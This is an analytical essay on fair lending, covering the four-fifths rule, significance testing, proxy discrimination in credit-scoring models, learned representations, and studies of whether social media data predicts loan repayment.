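In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. An employer had to validate a hiring test (show that it was related to the job) only if the test had an adverse impact on some group, so the agencies had to decide how large a difference between groups counted. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (EEOC, 2024).

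In EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, a 1979 commentary, the agencies described the rule as a "practical means of keeping the attention of the enforcement agencies on serious discrepancies". They did not regard 0.80 as the boundary between lawful and unlawful hiring. Under the Guidelines, a difference too small to violate the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on very few decisions or if a recruiting drive has made the applicant pool unusual.

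The Guidelines cover only employment decisions, and they leave out age and disability. No lending statute adopts the four-fifths rule. Applying the rule to credit relies on an analogy to employment law, as much of the doctrine does, but this analogy is looser than the one to *Griggs* because the agencies chose 0.80 mainly to set their own priorities.

The Guidelines may not last much longer even for employers. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026) that the Guidelines were still in effect but unlawful and unconstitutional. It objected mainly to the validation requirements, which list up to 34 "essential" items of documentation. It also objected that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some group, but that is a weak argument against the four-fifths rule in particular,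 since the rule lets employers ignore most small differences.

The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring rules. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts, effective January 2027. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the rescission has gone to the White House for review. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Rescission would not formally affect lenders, whom the Guidelines never covered, but it would weaken the best official source for the 0.80 figure.

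### How a screen became a definition

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise computer scientists for treating the rule as the legal doctrine. A 2015 paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues defined a data set as having disparate impact if the minority's rate of favourable outcomes was no more than 80 per cent of the majority's. This definition omits the restriction to employment and the defences an employer can raise. It also compares each group with the majority, whereas the Guidelines use the group with the highest rate, which can change the result. Suppose a lender approves 57 per cent of Black applicants, 70 per cent of white applicants and 80 per cent of Asian applicants. The Black approval rate is 81 per cent of the white rate, which passes, but 71 per cent of the Asian rate, which fails.

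The definition then spread through software. Six of the seven fairness toolkits that Watkins and colleagues examined, including one for monitoring mortgage lending, suggested the 80 per cent threshold. One toolkit also applied the threshold to error rates, a use with no basis in the Guidelines.

They argue that in court a ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, and that judges give more weight to tests of statistical significance. They cite *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a case about the Boston police department's use of hair tests for drugs. About 99 per cent of Black officers passed, as did nearly all white officers, so the ratio was close to 1. The First Circuit still held that the officers had shown a disparate impact, because the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

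That is convincing about courts, but the paper expressly leaves out how regulators and compliance departments use the rule, and lenders are most likely to encounter it through them. Sharma (2026), writing from within the lending company Upstart in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, describes adverse impact ratios as the measure practitioners use to establish whether disparate impact exists.

### Approvals and refusals

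Suppose the lender approves 70 per cent of its white applicants and 54 per cent of its Black applicants. The ratio is 0.54/0.70, or 0.77, so the rule flags the model. The lender then loosens its cutoff and approves 90 per cent of white applicants and 80 per cent of Black applicants. The ratio rises to 0.89 and the model passes. But the refusal rate for Black applicants has gone from about one and a half times the white rate (46 per cent against 30) to twice the white rate (20 per cent against 10).

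The same model produces every row of this table if each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread and the two averages are 0.43 standard deviations apart.

| White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio | Black refusal rate divided by white refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 0.57 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 54% | 0.77 | 1.5 |
| 76% | 61% | 0.80 | 1.6 |
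| 90% | 80% | 0.89 | 2.0 |

A lender that fails the rule with a 70 per cent approval rate could pass by approving slightly more people of both races. The higher ratio would reflect a real benefit to the additional borrowers, but it would be no evidence that the model treats Black applicants any better. The rule is also much harder for selective lenders to pass. A lender that approves 90 per cent of a group can never have a ratio below 0.90 for that group, even if it approves everyone in the other groups. A lender that approves only a minority of applicants can fail badly using the same credit score.

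The agencies knew about this problem in 1979. In one of their examples, a rule against hiring people with arrest records disqualifies 10 per cent of Hispanic people and 4 per cent of non-Hispanic white people. The ratio of the selection rates is 90/96, or 0.94. The agencies would still find an adverse impact, because the rule disqualifies Hispanic people two and a half times as often.

### Sample size

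The ratio also does not account for the number of decisions used to calculate it. Suppose a small lender approves 56 of 80 white applicants (70 per cent) and 11 of 20 Black applicants (55 per cent). The ratio is 0.79, just under the threshold. Approving one more Black applicant would raise it to 0.86.

A significance test estimates how often chance would produce a gap at least this large if both groups had the same underlying approval rate. For two approval rates, the usual statistic is

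*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the groups' approval rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the approval rate for everyone together. By convention, a gap is significant if *z* is above 1.96 in either direction, which chance alone would produce about 5 per cent of the time.

For the small lender, *z* is 0.15/0.118, or about 1.3. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five, so the result is not significant. For the hypothetical lender's 10,000 applicants, with approval rates of 70 and 54 per cent, *z* is 0.16/0.0118, or about 13.6, so chance is not a plausible explanation. At the looser cutoff, *z* is still about 12.3, so a court that relied on significance would find a disparity even though the four-fifths rule does not flag one.

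The EEOC commentary gives an example similar to the small lender's case. An employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, so the Black hiring rate is 0.75 times the white rate. The agencies would not normally act, because if one job had gone to a Black applicant instead of a white one, the Black hiring rate would have been higher than the white rate.

The agencies preferred the four-fifths rule to significance tests because such tests often miss even a large real difference when an employer hires few people. This reason doesn't apply to a lender with thousands of applicants, where the tests can detect very small differences. With the hypothetical lender's numbers, approval rates of 70 and 67.7 per cent differ significantly, although their ratio is 0.97. With a million applicants, a gap of a quarter of a percentage point would be significant. A significant result shows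 that a gap is probably real, but not that it is large enough to matter, so a plaintiff would want to report both the ratio and the test result.

### Scores and prices

An adverse impact ratio requires a yes-or-no decision. For scores, credit limits and interest rates, analysts often use the standardised mean difference. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual values spread around the average. If white applicants average 680 on a score, Black applicants average 650 and the standard deviation is 70, the standardised mean difference is 30/70, or 0.43. (Some analysts use the standard deviation of all applicants and others combine the groups' separate ones, so the figure can vary a little with the formula.)

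The same gap produced every row of the table. The standardised mean difference doesn't depend on the cutoff, so it can stay at 0.43 while the ratio moves from failing to passing. The mean difference better describes a score that a company sells to many lenders, each with its own cutoff, while the ratio better describes what happened to one lender's applicants.

The two measures can give different results in other ways too. A lender that approves everyone has a ratio of exactly 1, even if it charges Black borrowers an average of 14 per cent interest and white borrowers 12 per cent. If the standard deviation of its rates is 5 points, the standardised mean difference is 0.4. The standardised mean difference can also be zero when approval rates differ, because two groups can have the same average score but different spreads. Suppose both groups' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 650,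 but the standard deviation is 30 for white applicants and 90 for Black applicants. With a cutoff of 610, the lender approves about 91 per cent of white applicants and 67 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.74.

### Who counts as an applicant, and in which group

All of these measures start from the people who applied. Watkins and colleagues note that courts have sometimes accepted general population figures instead and sometimes rejected a comparison group as too broad. The choice matters a lot for a social media score because the request for data may itself deter people from applying.

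Suppose the hypothetical lender requires access to photographs and contacts, and 400 Black applicants whom the model would have rejected abandon their applications. The lender still approves 1,080 Black applicants, but out of 1,600 instead of 2,000. The ratio rises from 0.77 to 0.96, although no additional applicant receives a loan. Under the EEOC commentary, people who withdraw no longer count as applicants, but an employer may have to justify a requirement that disproportionately discourages one group. A plaintiff could make the same argument against a lender if there were a record of the people who withdrew.

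Attracting more applicants can lower the ratio. If an advertising campaign brings in another 1,000 Black applicants and the lender approves 300 of them, it makes more loans to Black borrowers, but its ratio falls to 0.66. The Guidelines' exception for unusual applicant pools is meant for cases like this.

Averages can also hide differences within a group. Suppose half of the Black applicants write their posts in African American English, and the model approves 50 per cent of that half and 90 per cent of the other. The overall rate for Black applicants is 70 per cent. If the white rate is also 70 per cent, the ratio is 1, but the model may still be penalising some Black applicants for writing in African American English, a proxy for race.

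Combinations of race and sex raise a similar difficulty. The agencies did not require employers to compare subgroups such as Black women and white men, because they assumed that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have one on a combination of the two. This assumption can easily fail. Suppose the hypothetical lender has equal numbers of men and women of each race, and approves 71 per cent of white men, 69 per cent of white women, 66 per cent of Black men and 50 per cent of Black women. The ratio by race is 0.83 and the ratio by sex is 0.93, so the lender passes both comparisons. But the approval rate for Black women is only 0.70 times the rate for white men. Investigators can still compare subgroups, since the agencies added that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination.

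The rule is even harder to apply to small groups and religious groups. The Guidelines do not require employers to test groups that make up less than about 2 per cent of the labour force or the applicants, and they require records of sex, race and ethnicity but not religion. A model that marks down photographs of men in turbans would mostly affect Sikhs, who are well under 1 per cent of the US population. Even if the lender recorded religion, it might have too few Sikh applicants for either the ratio or a significance test to be reliable.

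### Outcomes and causes

The more basic limit is that the four-fifths rule measures only outcomes. Suppose two lenders each approve 70 per cent of white applicants and 54 per cent of Black applicants. One uses only bank balances, which differ by race on average. The other uses a model that infers race from photographs and lowers Black applicants' scores. Both lenders have a ratio of 0.77. The rule cannot distinguish them because its formula includes only approval rates, not the inputs to each lender's decisions.

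A passing ratio doesn't rule out a proxy either. The second lender could leave the photographs in its model and loosen its cutoff until the ratio reached 0.89. Under the Guidelines, the agencies would usually stop there, because they examine the parts of a selection process only if the whole process has an adverse impact. *Connecticut v. Teal* rejected that approach as a defence in court, at least for pass-fail requirements. A compliance department that uses the overall ratio to decide which models to examine closely could miss the photographs.

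Finding a proxy requires separately measuring how well a feature reveals membership in a protected group. That measurement need not match the disparity in approvals. A photograph may reveal race almost perfectly but have no effect on the score, or reveal it imperfectly but cause most of the gap in approvals. Sharma proposes a test that flags a feature if members of a protected group are heavily concentrated in some range of its values. The test does not use the lender's decisions, so it can find a proxy before the lender has approved anyone, but it cannot show that the proxy did harm.

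*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 35 people in and around the industry, reports that lenders also treat the two tasks separately. Staff review a model's features for protected attributes and obvious proxies. They also test the riskiest models, such as those for underwriting and pricing, for disparate impact. Some institutions sort variables into green, yellow and red lists. That works reasonably well for a named variable like a postcode, but not for the unnamed numbers in a learned representation.

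## Formal results on proxies and learned representations

Lawyers and computer scientists define a proxy in several ways, and a feature can meet some definitions but not others. Some definitions concern how much the feature reveals about an applicant's race, while others concern why it predicts default.

### Definitions of proxy discrimination

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, treat proxy discrimination as a kind of disparate impact in which a neutral practice is useful to a firm at least partly because it falls more heavily on a protected group. In their example, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that promotes African Americans' access to genetic testing for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family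 history of these cancers, so the insurer is discriminating by proxy against people with a genetic risk. The higher price also falls mainly on African Americans, but Prince and Schwarcz regard that effect as incidental, since membership would probably predict claims equally well in a model that included race.

Their check controls for the protected attribute and tests whether the feature still predicts the outcome. Suppose 15 per cent of the hypothetical lender's Black applicants and 10 per cent of its white applicants would default, and 1,000 Black applicants and 400 white applicants follow a certain musician. Within each race, followers default exactly as often as non-followers. Across all applicants, though, 13.6 per cent of followers and 10.6 per cent of non-followers default, only because following the musician predicts race. A model without race data can therefore learn to mark followers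 down.

Real features are rarely this clear-cut. If followers also defaulted slightly more often than other people of their own race, Prince and Schwarcz would still call the practice proxy discrimination, because following the musician would still predict default partly through race. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, cite a narrower definition from the Federal Reserve, under which, as Sharma describes it, the feature must predict the outcome only through its association with the group. Very few features would meet that definition. Gillis (2022) points out in *The Input Fallacy* that even a postcode, the standard example of a proxy for race, contains other information about default, such as local movements in house prices.

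In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) distinguish proxy capacity, which is how much a feature reveals about a protected attribute, from proxy use, which is whether the model relies on that information. Following the musician has proxy capacity whatever the lender is trying to predict, because 71 per cent of followers are Black, compared with 20 per cent of all applicants. Weerts and colleagues wrote their framework for the European law of direct discrimination, which roughly corresponds to disparate treatment. They intend it to identify the clearest cases, and warn that a model it doesn't identify may still discriminate directly.

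Causal definitions concern how the link between race and the score arises. An analyst draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and decides which paths from race to the score are acceptable. If discrimination by employers lowers Black applicants' incomes, and low income leads to default, one path runs through income, which most people accept as a ground for refusing a loan. Another path runs through the musician, who has no effect on anyone's repayments. Causal definitions are probably closest to what people ordinarily mean by a proxy, but drawing the diagram requires knowledge that lenders don't have. Gillis argues that nobody has a good enough model of what causes default, and that machine learning supplies only correlations. For example, owning an Android phone may predict default, but buying a different phone would hardly change the owner's risk.

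If race predicts default only because the lender has no measure of wealth, better data on wealth will make proxies for race less useful. More data does not help in the same way when a protected attribute itself affects repayment, as Gillis thinks age and marital status may. Prince and Schwarcz consider unintentional proxy discrimination "virtually inevitable" when permitted data cannot more directly capture the information that makes an attribute predictive. If a lender removes the obvious proxies, the model will use less obvious ones instead.

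### The case against policing inputs

Gillis uses the term "the input fallacy" for the belief that lenders can prevent discrimination by controlling a model's inputs. She tested it on mortgage applications from the Boston area, with more than 40 variables for each applicant. The data did not record defaults, so she simulated them, which makes her results on default risk only illustrative. Her results on recovering protected attributes use the recorded data.

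She used the other variables to predict whether an applicant was older than the local median, with an AUC of 0.84, and marital status, with an AUC of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the variables were conventional, so a lender with photographs and friend lists could presumably predict both more accurately.

Removing proxies as well did not solve the problem. When Gillis dropped race and the ten variables most correlated with it, the gap in predicted risk between white and minority applicants narrowed but did not close. Some of the narrowing occurred simply because a model with fewer variables makes everyone's predictions more alike. She also reports that the mortgage variables together identified Black applicants more accurately than postcodes did. (The article prints AUCs of 0.86 for postcodes and 0.79 for the mortgage variables, which contradicts her text and graph,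 so the labels are probably swapped.)

Leaving out race can even widen a gap. In another of Gillis's simulations, Black and white applicants have equal ability, but discrimination in admissions keeps some able minority applicants out of college. A model that uses only college attendance overestimates their risk. A model that also uses race can learn that not attending college is weaker evidence of low ability for minority applicants. The error can also go the other way. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained without race or gender on a fintech lending platform's data overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race and gender corrected both errors, but doing so would violate fair lending law and raise Black borrowers' estimated risk.

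A third approach is to test inputs in advance and allow only those that pass. In *Algorithmic Accountability*, Bartlett and other colleagues propose the input accountability test, which splits each variable into a part that predicts the legitimate target, here creditworthiness, and a remainder. If the remainder correlates with a protected attribute, the lender must drop the variable. Gillis replies that even traditional credit variables would probably fail. She adds that a short list of approved variables would make predictions less accurate and exclude people whose creditworthiness is visible only in newer kinds of data.

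Gillis proposes that regulators test outcomes by running a lender's pricing rule on a set of hypothetical borrowers. They would then check whether similar borrowers of different races received similar prices and whether the rule widened racial gaps compared with some baseline. *Algorithmic Accountability* objects that policies focused on outputs may permit illegitimate discrimination or require corrections that courts would reject.

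Gillis's proposal also has a difficulty, because the regulator has to decide which characteristics make two borrowers similar. If the list includes the average credit rating of a borrower's friends, any disparity that this average causes will count as explained. Gillis acknowledges that the choice strongly affects the result. The regulator therefore still has to make a judgment about inputs, but can make it openly and without interpreting each lender's model.

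*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on "proxy power". A cap is more flexible than a ban. But a cap on each variable separately would miss combinations like those left in Gillis's data, and a cap on all the inputs together would have to be high enough to allow ordinary mortgage data.

### How much information a violation requires

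In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) proved how well a data set must predict a protected attribute before a decision based on it can violate the four-fifths rule. The paper, which appeared at a conference in 2015, introduced the simplified definition of disparate impact that later spread through fairness software.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of how well someone can predict race. Since 80 per cent of the hypothetical lender's applicants are white, a program that labels everyone white is 80 per cent accurate. The theorem instead uses the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for the two groups. That program is right about every white applicant and wrong about every Black applicant, so its balanced error rate is 1/2, the same as for tossing a coin.

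The proof treats the lender's decisions as guesses about race. Let *b* be the share of Black applicants the lender approves and *w* the share of white applicants. Guess that everyone approved is white and everyone refused is Black. The guess is wrong for the Black applicants who were approved, a share *b*, and the white applicants who were refused, a share 1 − *w*. The balanced error rate is therefore

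(*b* + 1 − *w*)/2 = 1/2 − (*w* − *b*)/2

Decisions violate the four-fifths rule if *b*/*w* is 0.8 or less (Feldman and colleagues count exactly 0.8 as a violation). Then *w* is at least 1.25*b*, so the gap *w* − *b* is at least *b*/4. Substituting this gap gives a balanced error rate of at most 1/2 − *b*/8, so any decision rule that violates the four-fifths rule predicts race at least that well.

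The argument also works in reverse. Suppose a program predicts race from the lender's data with a balanced error rate of at most 1/2 − *b*/8, where *b* is now the share of Black applicants it mistakes for white. A lender that approved exactly the people the program labels white would approve a share *b* of Black applicants and at least 1.25*b* of white applicants, which violates the rule. So for a given *b*, a violation is possible exactly when such a program exists.

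If the lender approves 54 per cent of Black applicants, the threshold is 1/2 − 0.54/8, or 0.4325. Random guessing has a balanced error rate of 0.5, so data that predicts race only slightly better than chance is enough for a violation. The hypothetical lender approves 70 per cent of white applicants, so its decisions have a balanced error rate of (0.54 + 0.30)/2, or 0.42. For a lender that approves 17 per cent of Black applicants, the threshold rises to 0.479, so data that predicts race even less accurately is enough.

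The theorem shows what a decision rule could do with the data, not that a particular model discriminates. The proof uses a hypothetical lender that approves people because a program has labelled them white, but a model trained to predict default might barely use the same information.

In principle, the theorem is more useful for clearing a data set. If no program can predict race well enough from the data, no lender can violate the four-fifths rule with it, whatever model the lender uses. An outsider could check this with the applicants' features and race, without the lender's model. But failing to find a good predictor does not prove that none exists, and Feldman and colleagues note that a stronger classifier makes the check more sensitive. The threshold also depends on the approval rate. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows that a high balanced error rate alone does not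 guarantee compliance. For example, a lender that approves 1 per cent of white applicants and no Black applicants has an adverse impact ratio of zero, but its decisions predict race with a balanced error rate of 0.495.

Few data sets that a lender would want to use could pass such a check. Gillis's mortgage variables would probably fail, and a social media profile almost certainly would.

### Testing one feature at a time

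The theorem applies to the data as a whole, but compliance staff usually review one feature at a time. Sharma's distributional proxy test is meant for such reviews. It divides a feature's values into regions, such as ten ranges with equal numbers of people, and calculates the protected group's share in each. If the largest share reaches a threshold *T*, the feature counts as a proxy.

A single fixed threshold would treat small groups differently from large ones. If the lender flagged a feature only when some region was 95 per cent Black, or 95 per cent Sikh, the rule would demand far more evidence for the rarer group. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of the evidence, *B*. This is how many times more common the region's values must be among members of the group than among everyone else. If *p* is the group's share of all applicants, Bayes' rule gives

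*T* = *Bp*/(1 − *p* + *Bp*)

With *B* = 19 and *p* = 0.2, the threshold is 3.8/4.6, or 0.826. It falls to about 0.087 for a group that makes up 0.5 per cent of applicants. A photograph feature would therefore count as a proxy for being Sikh if Sikhs made up 9 per cent of the applicants in one region.

Sharma compared the test with more familiar measures on 10,000 artificial records, 20 per cent of them from the protected group. The table shows the average results for three kinds of feature when the features were strongly associated with the group.

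| Feature | Largest group share in any region | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group share rises steadily with the feature | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Group concentrated in one narrow range | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Yes-or-no feature that is "yes" for 1 per cent of people | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

All three features exceed the threshold of 0.826, but AUC detects only the first. Correlation misses the second almost entirely and is weak for the third. Both measures average over everyone, so they can miss a feature that reveals a few people's group membership with near certainty. A turban in a photograph is like the third feature. Most applicants without one are not Sikh, and many religious minorities are not Sikh either, but the few applicants who wear one are easy to identify.

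The comparison somewhat favors the new test. Cramér's V, another standard measure of association, was fairly high for the narrow-range feature, at 0.57. When Sharma reduced the strength of the association from 40 to 19 on the experiment's own scale, the average largest shares fell to between 0.74 and 0.81, below the threshold. The largest of ten noisy estimates also tends to be too high by chance, so Sharma recommends a cautious lower estimate of each share.

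Choosing *B* is a policy decision. Sharma suggests basing it on features that differ between groups but that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores. A lender that follows this advice builds existing practice into its definition of a proxy. The method also includes a way to adjust flagged features instead of deleting them. Upstart, Sharma's employer, funded the work and has applied for patents on parts of the method.

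### Proxies that no single feature contains

Testing features separately can miss a perfect proxy. Suppose the hypothetical lender records which side of a river each applicant lives on and which of two football clubs they support, and gets the following results.

| | Lives east of the river | Lives west of the river |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the eastern club | 4,000 white applicants | 1,000 Black applicants |
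| Supports the western club | 1,000 Black applicants | 4,000 white applicants |

Black people make up 20 per cent of all applicants, of those on each side of the river, and of each club's supporters. Neither feature alone reveals anything about race, so both would pass Sharma's test and tests based on AUC or correlation. Together, they identify every applicant's race. A weighted sum with a single cutoff could not separate the two groups completely, but it could use part of this pattern, for example by approving only eastern residents who support the eastern club, all of whom are white. A decision tree or a neural network could separate the groups completely.

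Proxies are more likely to build up from many weak hints. Suppose a favourite musician, a turn of phrase and three other features are each twice as common among Black applicants as among white applicants. Someone with one of these features has a one-in-three chance of being Black, far below the threshold. If the features are independent within each race, the ratios multiply, so all five together are 2⁵, or 32, times as common among Black applicants. Someone with all five then has an 89 per cent chance of being Black, which is above the threshold. Real features overlap, so more than five might be needed, but a social media profile can easily supply hundreds.

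Sharma acknowledges that the test does not cover complex proxies like these. Testing every combination is impractical because 1,000 features form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three. A reviewer can instead train a model to predict race from all the features at once, as Feldman and colleagues propose. This can show that the combined data reveals race, but it does not easily identify what to remove.

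### Rotating a representation

Rotating a learned representation together with the weights of a linear score leaves every applicant's score unchanged, but it can completely change the result of a feature-by-feature test.

Suppose a representation has 768 numbers, a common length for text models. The first number is 3 standard deviations higher on average for Black applicants than for white applicants, and the other 767 are random noise unrelated to race. Suppose also that all the numbers follow bell curves with the same spread within each race. Among the tenth of applicants with the highest values of the first number, about 99 per cent are then Black. Sharma's test would flag this number, and so would AUC, at 0.98.

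Rotating the representation can give each new number an equal share, positive or negative, of every old one. The racial gap in each new number is then 3/√768, or about 0.11 standard deviations. Among the tenth of applicants whose values on a new number most strongly indicate that they are Black, only about 23 per cent are, and the number's AUC is about 0.53. Each of the 768 numbers would pass a test with a threshold of 0.826.

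The new numbers retain all the original information. Adding them up with the right signs and dividing by √768 gives back the original first number exactly, so a score can depend on it as much as before. Deleting suspicious numbers doesn't help much, because if the lender deleted half of them, the remaining 384 would together still predict race with an AUC of 0.93.

Two lenders could therefore make identical decisions about every applicant, yet a review could flag a feature in only one lender's model. A lender could rotate its representation on purpose to pass the review, but the same thing can happen unintentionally, because training does not particularly favor encoding race in a single number. So a feature-by-feature review that works for bank balances is close to meaningless for a representation.

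Other tests do not have this weakness. The rotation leaves approval rates unchanged, so it does not change the result of the first step of the disparate impact test. A program that predicts race from a weighted sum of all 768 numbers also works equally well before and after the rotation.

### Is internal inference disparate treatment?

It is disputed whether a lender that uses a representation revealing race has treated applicants differently because of race. Gillis thinks that using race itself would probably be disparate treatment, and that more accurate predictions would be no defence. If a model's internal inference of race counts as using race, the lender cannot rely on business necessity; otherwise, the inference can be challenged only under an effects test.

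The argument for treating the use of proxies as disparate treatment is that the law forbids lenders from sorting people by race by any method. A model without a race field is formally blind to race, because two applicants who differ only in that field get the same score. But this blindness means little in practice if the model can reconstruct race from applicants' photographs and friends. Gillis expects that, for attributes that directly affect default, withholding the attribute from a model could eventually make no difference. Sharma also treats highly revealing features as a disparate treatment risk, and extends the concern to language models that can infer a writer's group from dialect.

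The argument against finding disparate treatment is that it requires intent, and a lender that trained a model only to predict default never chose race as a criterion. Prince and Schwarcz assume that a model cannot discriminate intentionally on its own, so they classify such cases as disparate impact. The 2026 amendment to Regulation B supports this view, since its proxy clause covers only criteria that someone designed or applied with a discriminatory purpose.

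Intent cannot simply mean hostility. If it did, as Gillis notes, a lender could put race directly into a model and defend itself by saying it wanted only accurate predictions, a practice that is unlikely to be lawful. The more plausible objection is that intent requires a person to select race as a criterion, and nobody does so when a model learns race from photographs.

If a representation were unlawful merely because someone could recover race from it, much ordinary mortgage data would be unlawful too. The distinction that Weerts and colleagues draw between proxy capacity and proxy use helps avoid this result. A plaintiff should have to show both that the representation contains racial information and that the score depends on it.

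It is difficult to prove that a credit score uses information about race. An investigator could remove the combination of numbers that best predicts race and see whether the scores change, but those numbers may also contain information about income or debt. Gillis argues that analysts usually cannot separate the part of a variable that acts as a proxy from the part that is independently informative. Her second-best solution is to compare how similar applicants of different races are treated, which requires deciding who counts as similar.

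The case for disparate treatment persuasively describes what happens to the applicant, but US courts are more likely to reject it, because accepting it would require them to find intent in a training procedure. The question matters most to people without a secure disparate impact claim, such as someone refused a credit card in a state without its own effects test.

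## Loan data on whether social media features predict repayment

A lender that relies on business necessity has to show that its score helps predict who will repay. Social media data should be judged by how much it improves predictions based on bank records and credit reports, because the lender could use those alone. A feature can predict default fairly well by itself and still add almost nothing to those predictions.

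Researchers usually report the gain as a change in AUC, often given as a percentage, where 50 per cent is no better than chance. Much of the evidence comes from 2006 to 2008 data from a single website, Prosper, an American marketplace where individuals bid to fund strangers' loans. Borrowers could describe themselves, post a photograph, join groups and list friends, and bidders saw all of this next to a credit grade.

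### Friends and groups

Two studies of the lending site Prosper seem to conflict on whether borrowers with social ties repay better. Lin, Prabhala and Viswanathan (2013), in *Judging Borrowers by the Company They Keep*, found that borrowers with friends on the site were more likely to get a loan, paid less interest and defaulted less often. Freedman and Jin (2014), in *The Information Value of Online Social Networks*, found that most social ties were associated with worse repayment. Freedman and Jin examined 293,808 listings, of which 25,008 became loans, and followed each loan for its full three years. They controlled for credit grade, credit history and loan terms.

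In a given month, members of a Prosper group were 0.6 percentage points more likely to be late or in default than comparable borrowers outside groups, and the expected annual return on their loans was 1.8 points lower. Loans that a friend endorsed in writing also had a lower return, by 0.8 points. But when the friend also put money into the loan, the borrower was 4.1 points less likely to be late or in default, and the return was 6 points higher.

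The two studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Lin and colleagues also found that the effect depended heavily on who the friends were and what they did. A friend who risks money on a loan has probably thought about whether the borrower will repay it, but only 1 per cent of the listings had an endorsement from a friend who also bid. Facebook friends have no money at stake, so they are more like the groups and the friends who endorsed without bidding. A model could still use such ties, because a tie that predicts default is as useful to it as one that predicts repayment, but these associations were small. Freedman and Jin also measured differences in repayment, which do not show how much the ties would improve a score's ranking of borrowers.

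Repayment also differed by type of group. Members of groups based on religion or ethnicity repaid somewhat better than members of most other groups, though the advantage was smaller than for alumni and workplace groups. A model trained on these loans could therefore learn to give higher scores to members of religious groups. The study controlled for whether a listing had a picture, but not for the race of the person in it.

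Wei, Yildirim and colleagues (2016), in *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data*, use a theoretical model to explain why friends might be informative at all. Each person has a hidden level of creditworthiness and prefers friends with a similar level. The lender sees only a noisy signal of it, such as a repayment record. Rearranging their result gives the lender's best estimate for person *i*:

*μᵢ* = (*c·yᵢ* + the sum of the friends' estimates) / (*c* + *dᵢ*)

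Here *yᵢ* is the person's own signal, *c* is the signal's precision and *dᵢ* is the number of friends. If *c* is 2 and an applicant has eight friends, her own record has a direct weight of 2/10, and her friends' estimates together have the other 8/10.

In this model, friends are informative only because people choose friends with similar creditworthiness, whereas real friendships also depend on race and religion. The paper contains no loan data, so it cannot show how large the gain would be in practice.

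Phone records can also reveal a social graph. *The Value of Big Data for Credit Scoring* (Óskarsdóttir, Bravo and colleagues, 2020) combined call records with bank data on credit card applicants and measured how closely each applicant's calls connected them to earlier defaulters. Adding the call data raised the AUC, and the most profitable model used calling behaviour alone. Some of that gain may come from how much applicants used their phones, which call records also show, rather than from their social ties.

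### Loan descriptions

The most detailed study of text is *When Words Sweat* by Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein (2019). They analysed 19,446 Prosper loans from 2007 and 2008, of which 35 per cent ended in default. For each loan description, they recorded length, spelling mistakes and the use of 1,052 common words and two-word phrases. They trained a combination of five models on nine tenths of the loans and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this with different splits.

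The text alone had an AUC of 66.7 per cent, compared with 70.7 per cent for the financial and demographic data. Adding the text to that data raised the AUC by about 1.9 percentage points (2.64 per cent). Netzer and colleagues estimated that an investor who used the text to pick 1,000 of these loans would have earned $57,571 more on $1 million.

Race, sex and age probably explain little of this gain, because the comparison model already included coders' judgments of all three from borrowers' photographs. The control is imperfect because coders could answer "cannot tell". The study also had no measure of religion, and the word "god" was twice as likely to appear in the description of a defaulted loan as in that of a repaid one. "Divorce" was more common among defaulters and "wedding" among people who repaid, so text may also act as a proxy for marital status.

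Bidders seem to have missed the association between "god" and default, since the word was more closely related to default than to whether a request got funding. A model trained on these loans might therefore penalise religious language more than the bidders did.

It is unclear how far the Prosper result applies to other lenders. In German loan listings, Dorfleitner and colleagues (2016) found no meaningful link between default and spelling errors, text length or words about family and separation. It is even less clear that the Prosper result applies to social media. Prosper's borrowers were writing to lenders about their finances, and some of the most predictive phrases, such as "payday loan", disclosed financial facts. Posts to friends presumably disclose fewer such facts.

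### Photographs

Freedman and Jin cite two studies of borrowers' photographs on Prosper. Pope and Sydnor (2011) found that listings with a Black person in the picture were 25 to 35 per cent less likely to get funding than listings from white borrowers with similar credit profiles. Black borrowers who got loans paid 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more interest. They also defaulted more often, and lenders earned less on their loans despite the higher rates.

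This finding makes it harder for a lender to defend the use of photographs. The pictures contained information about default that the credit profile did not, but at least some of that information was the borrower's race, so a model could become more accurate just by learning to recognise race.

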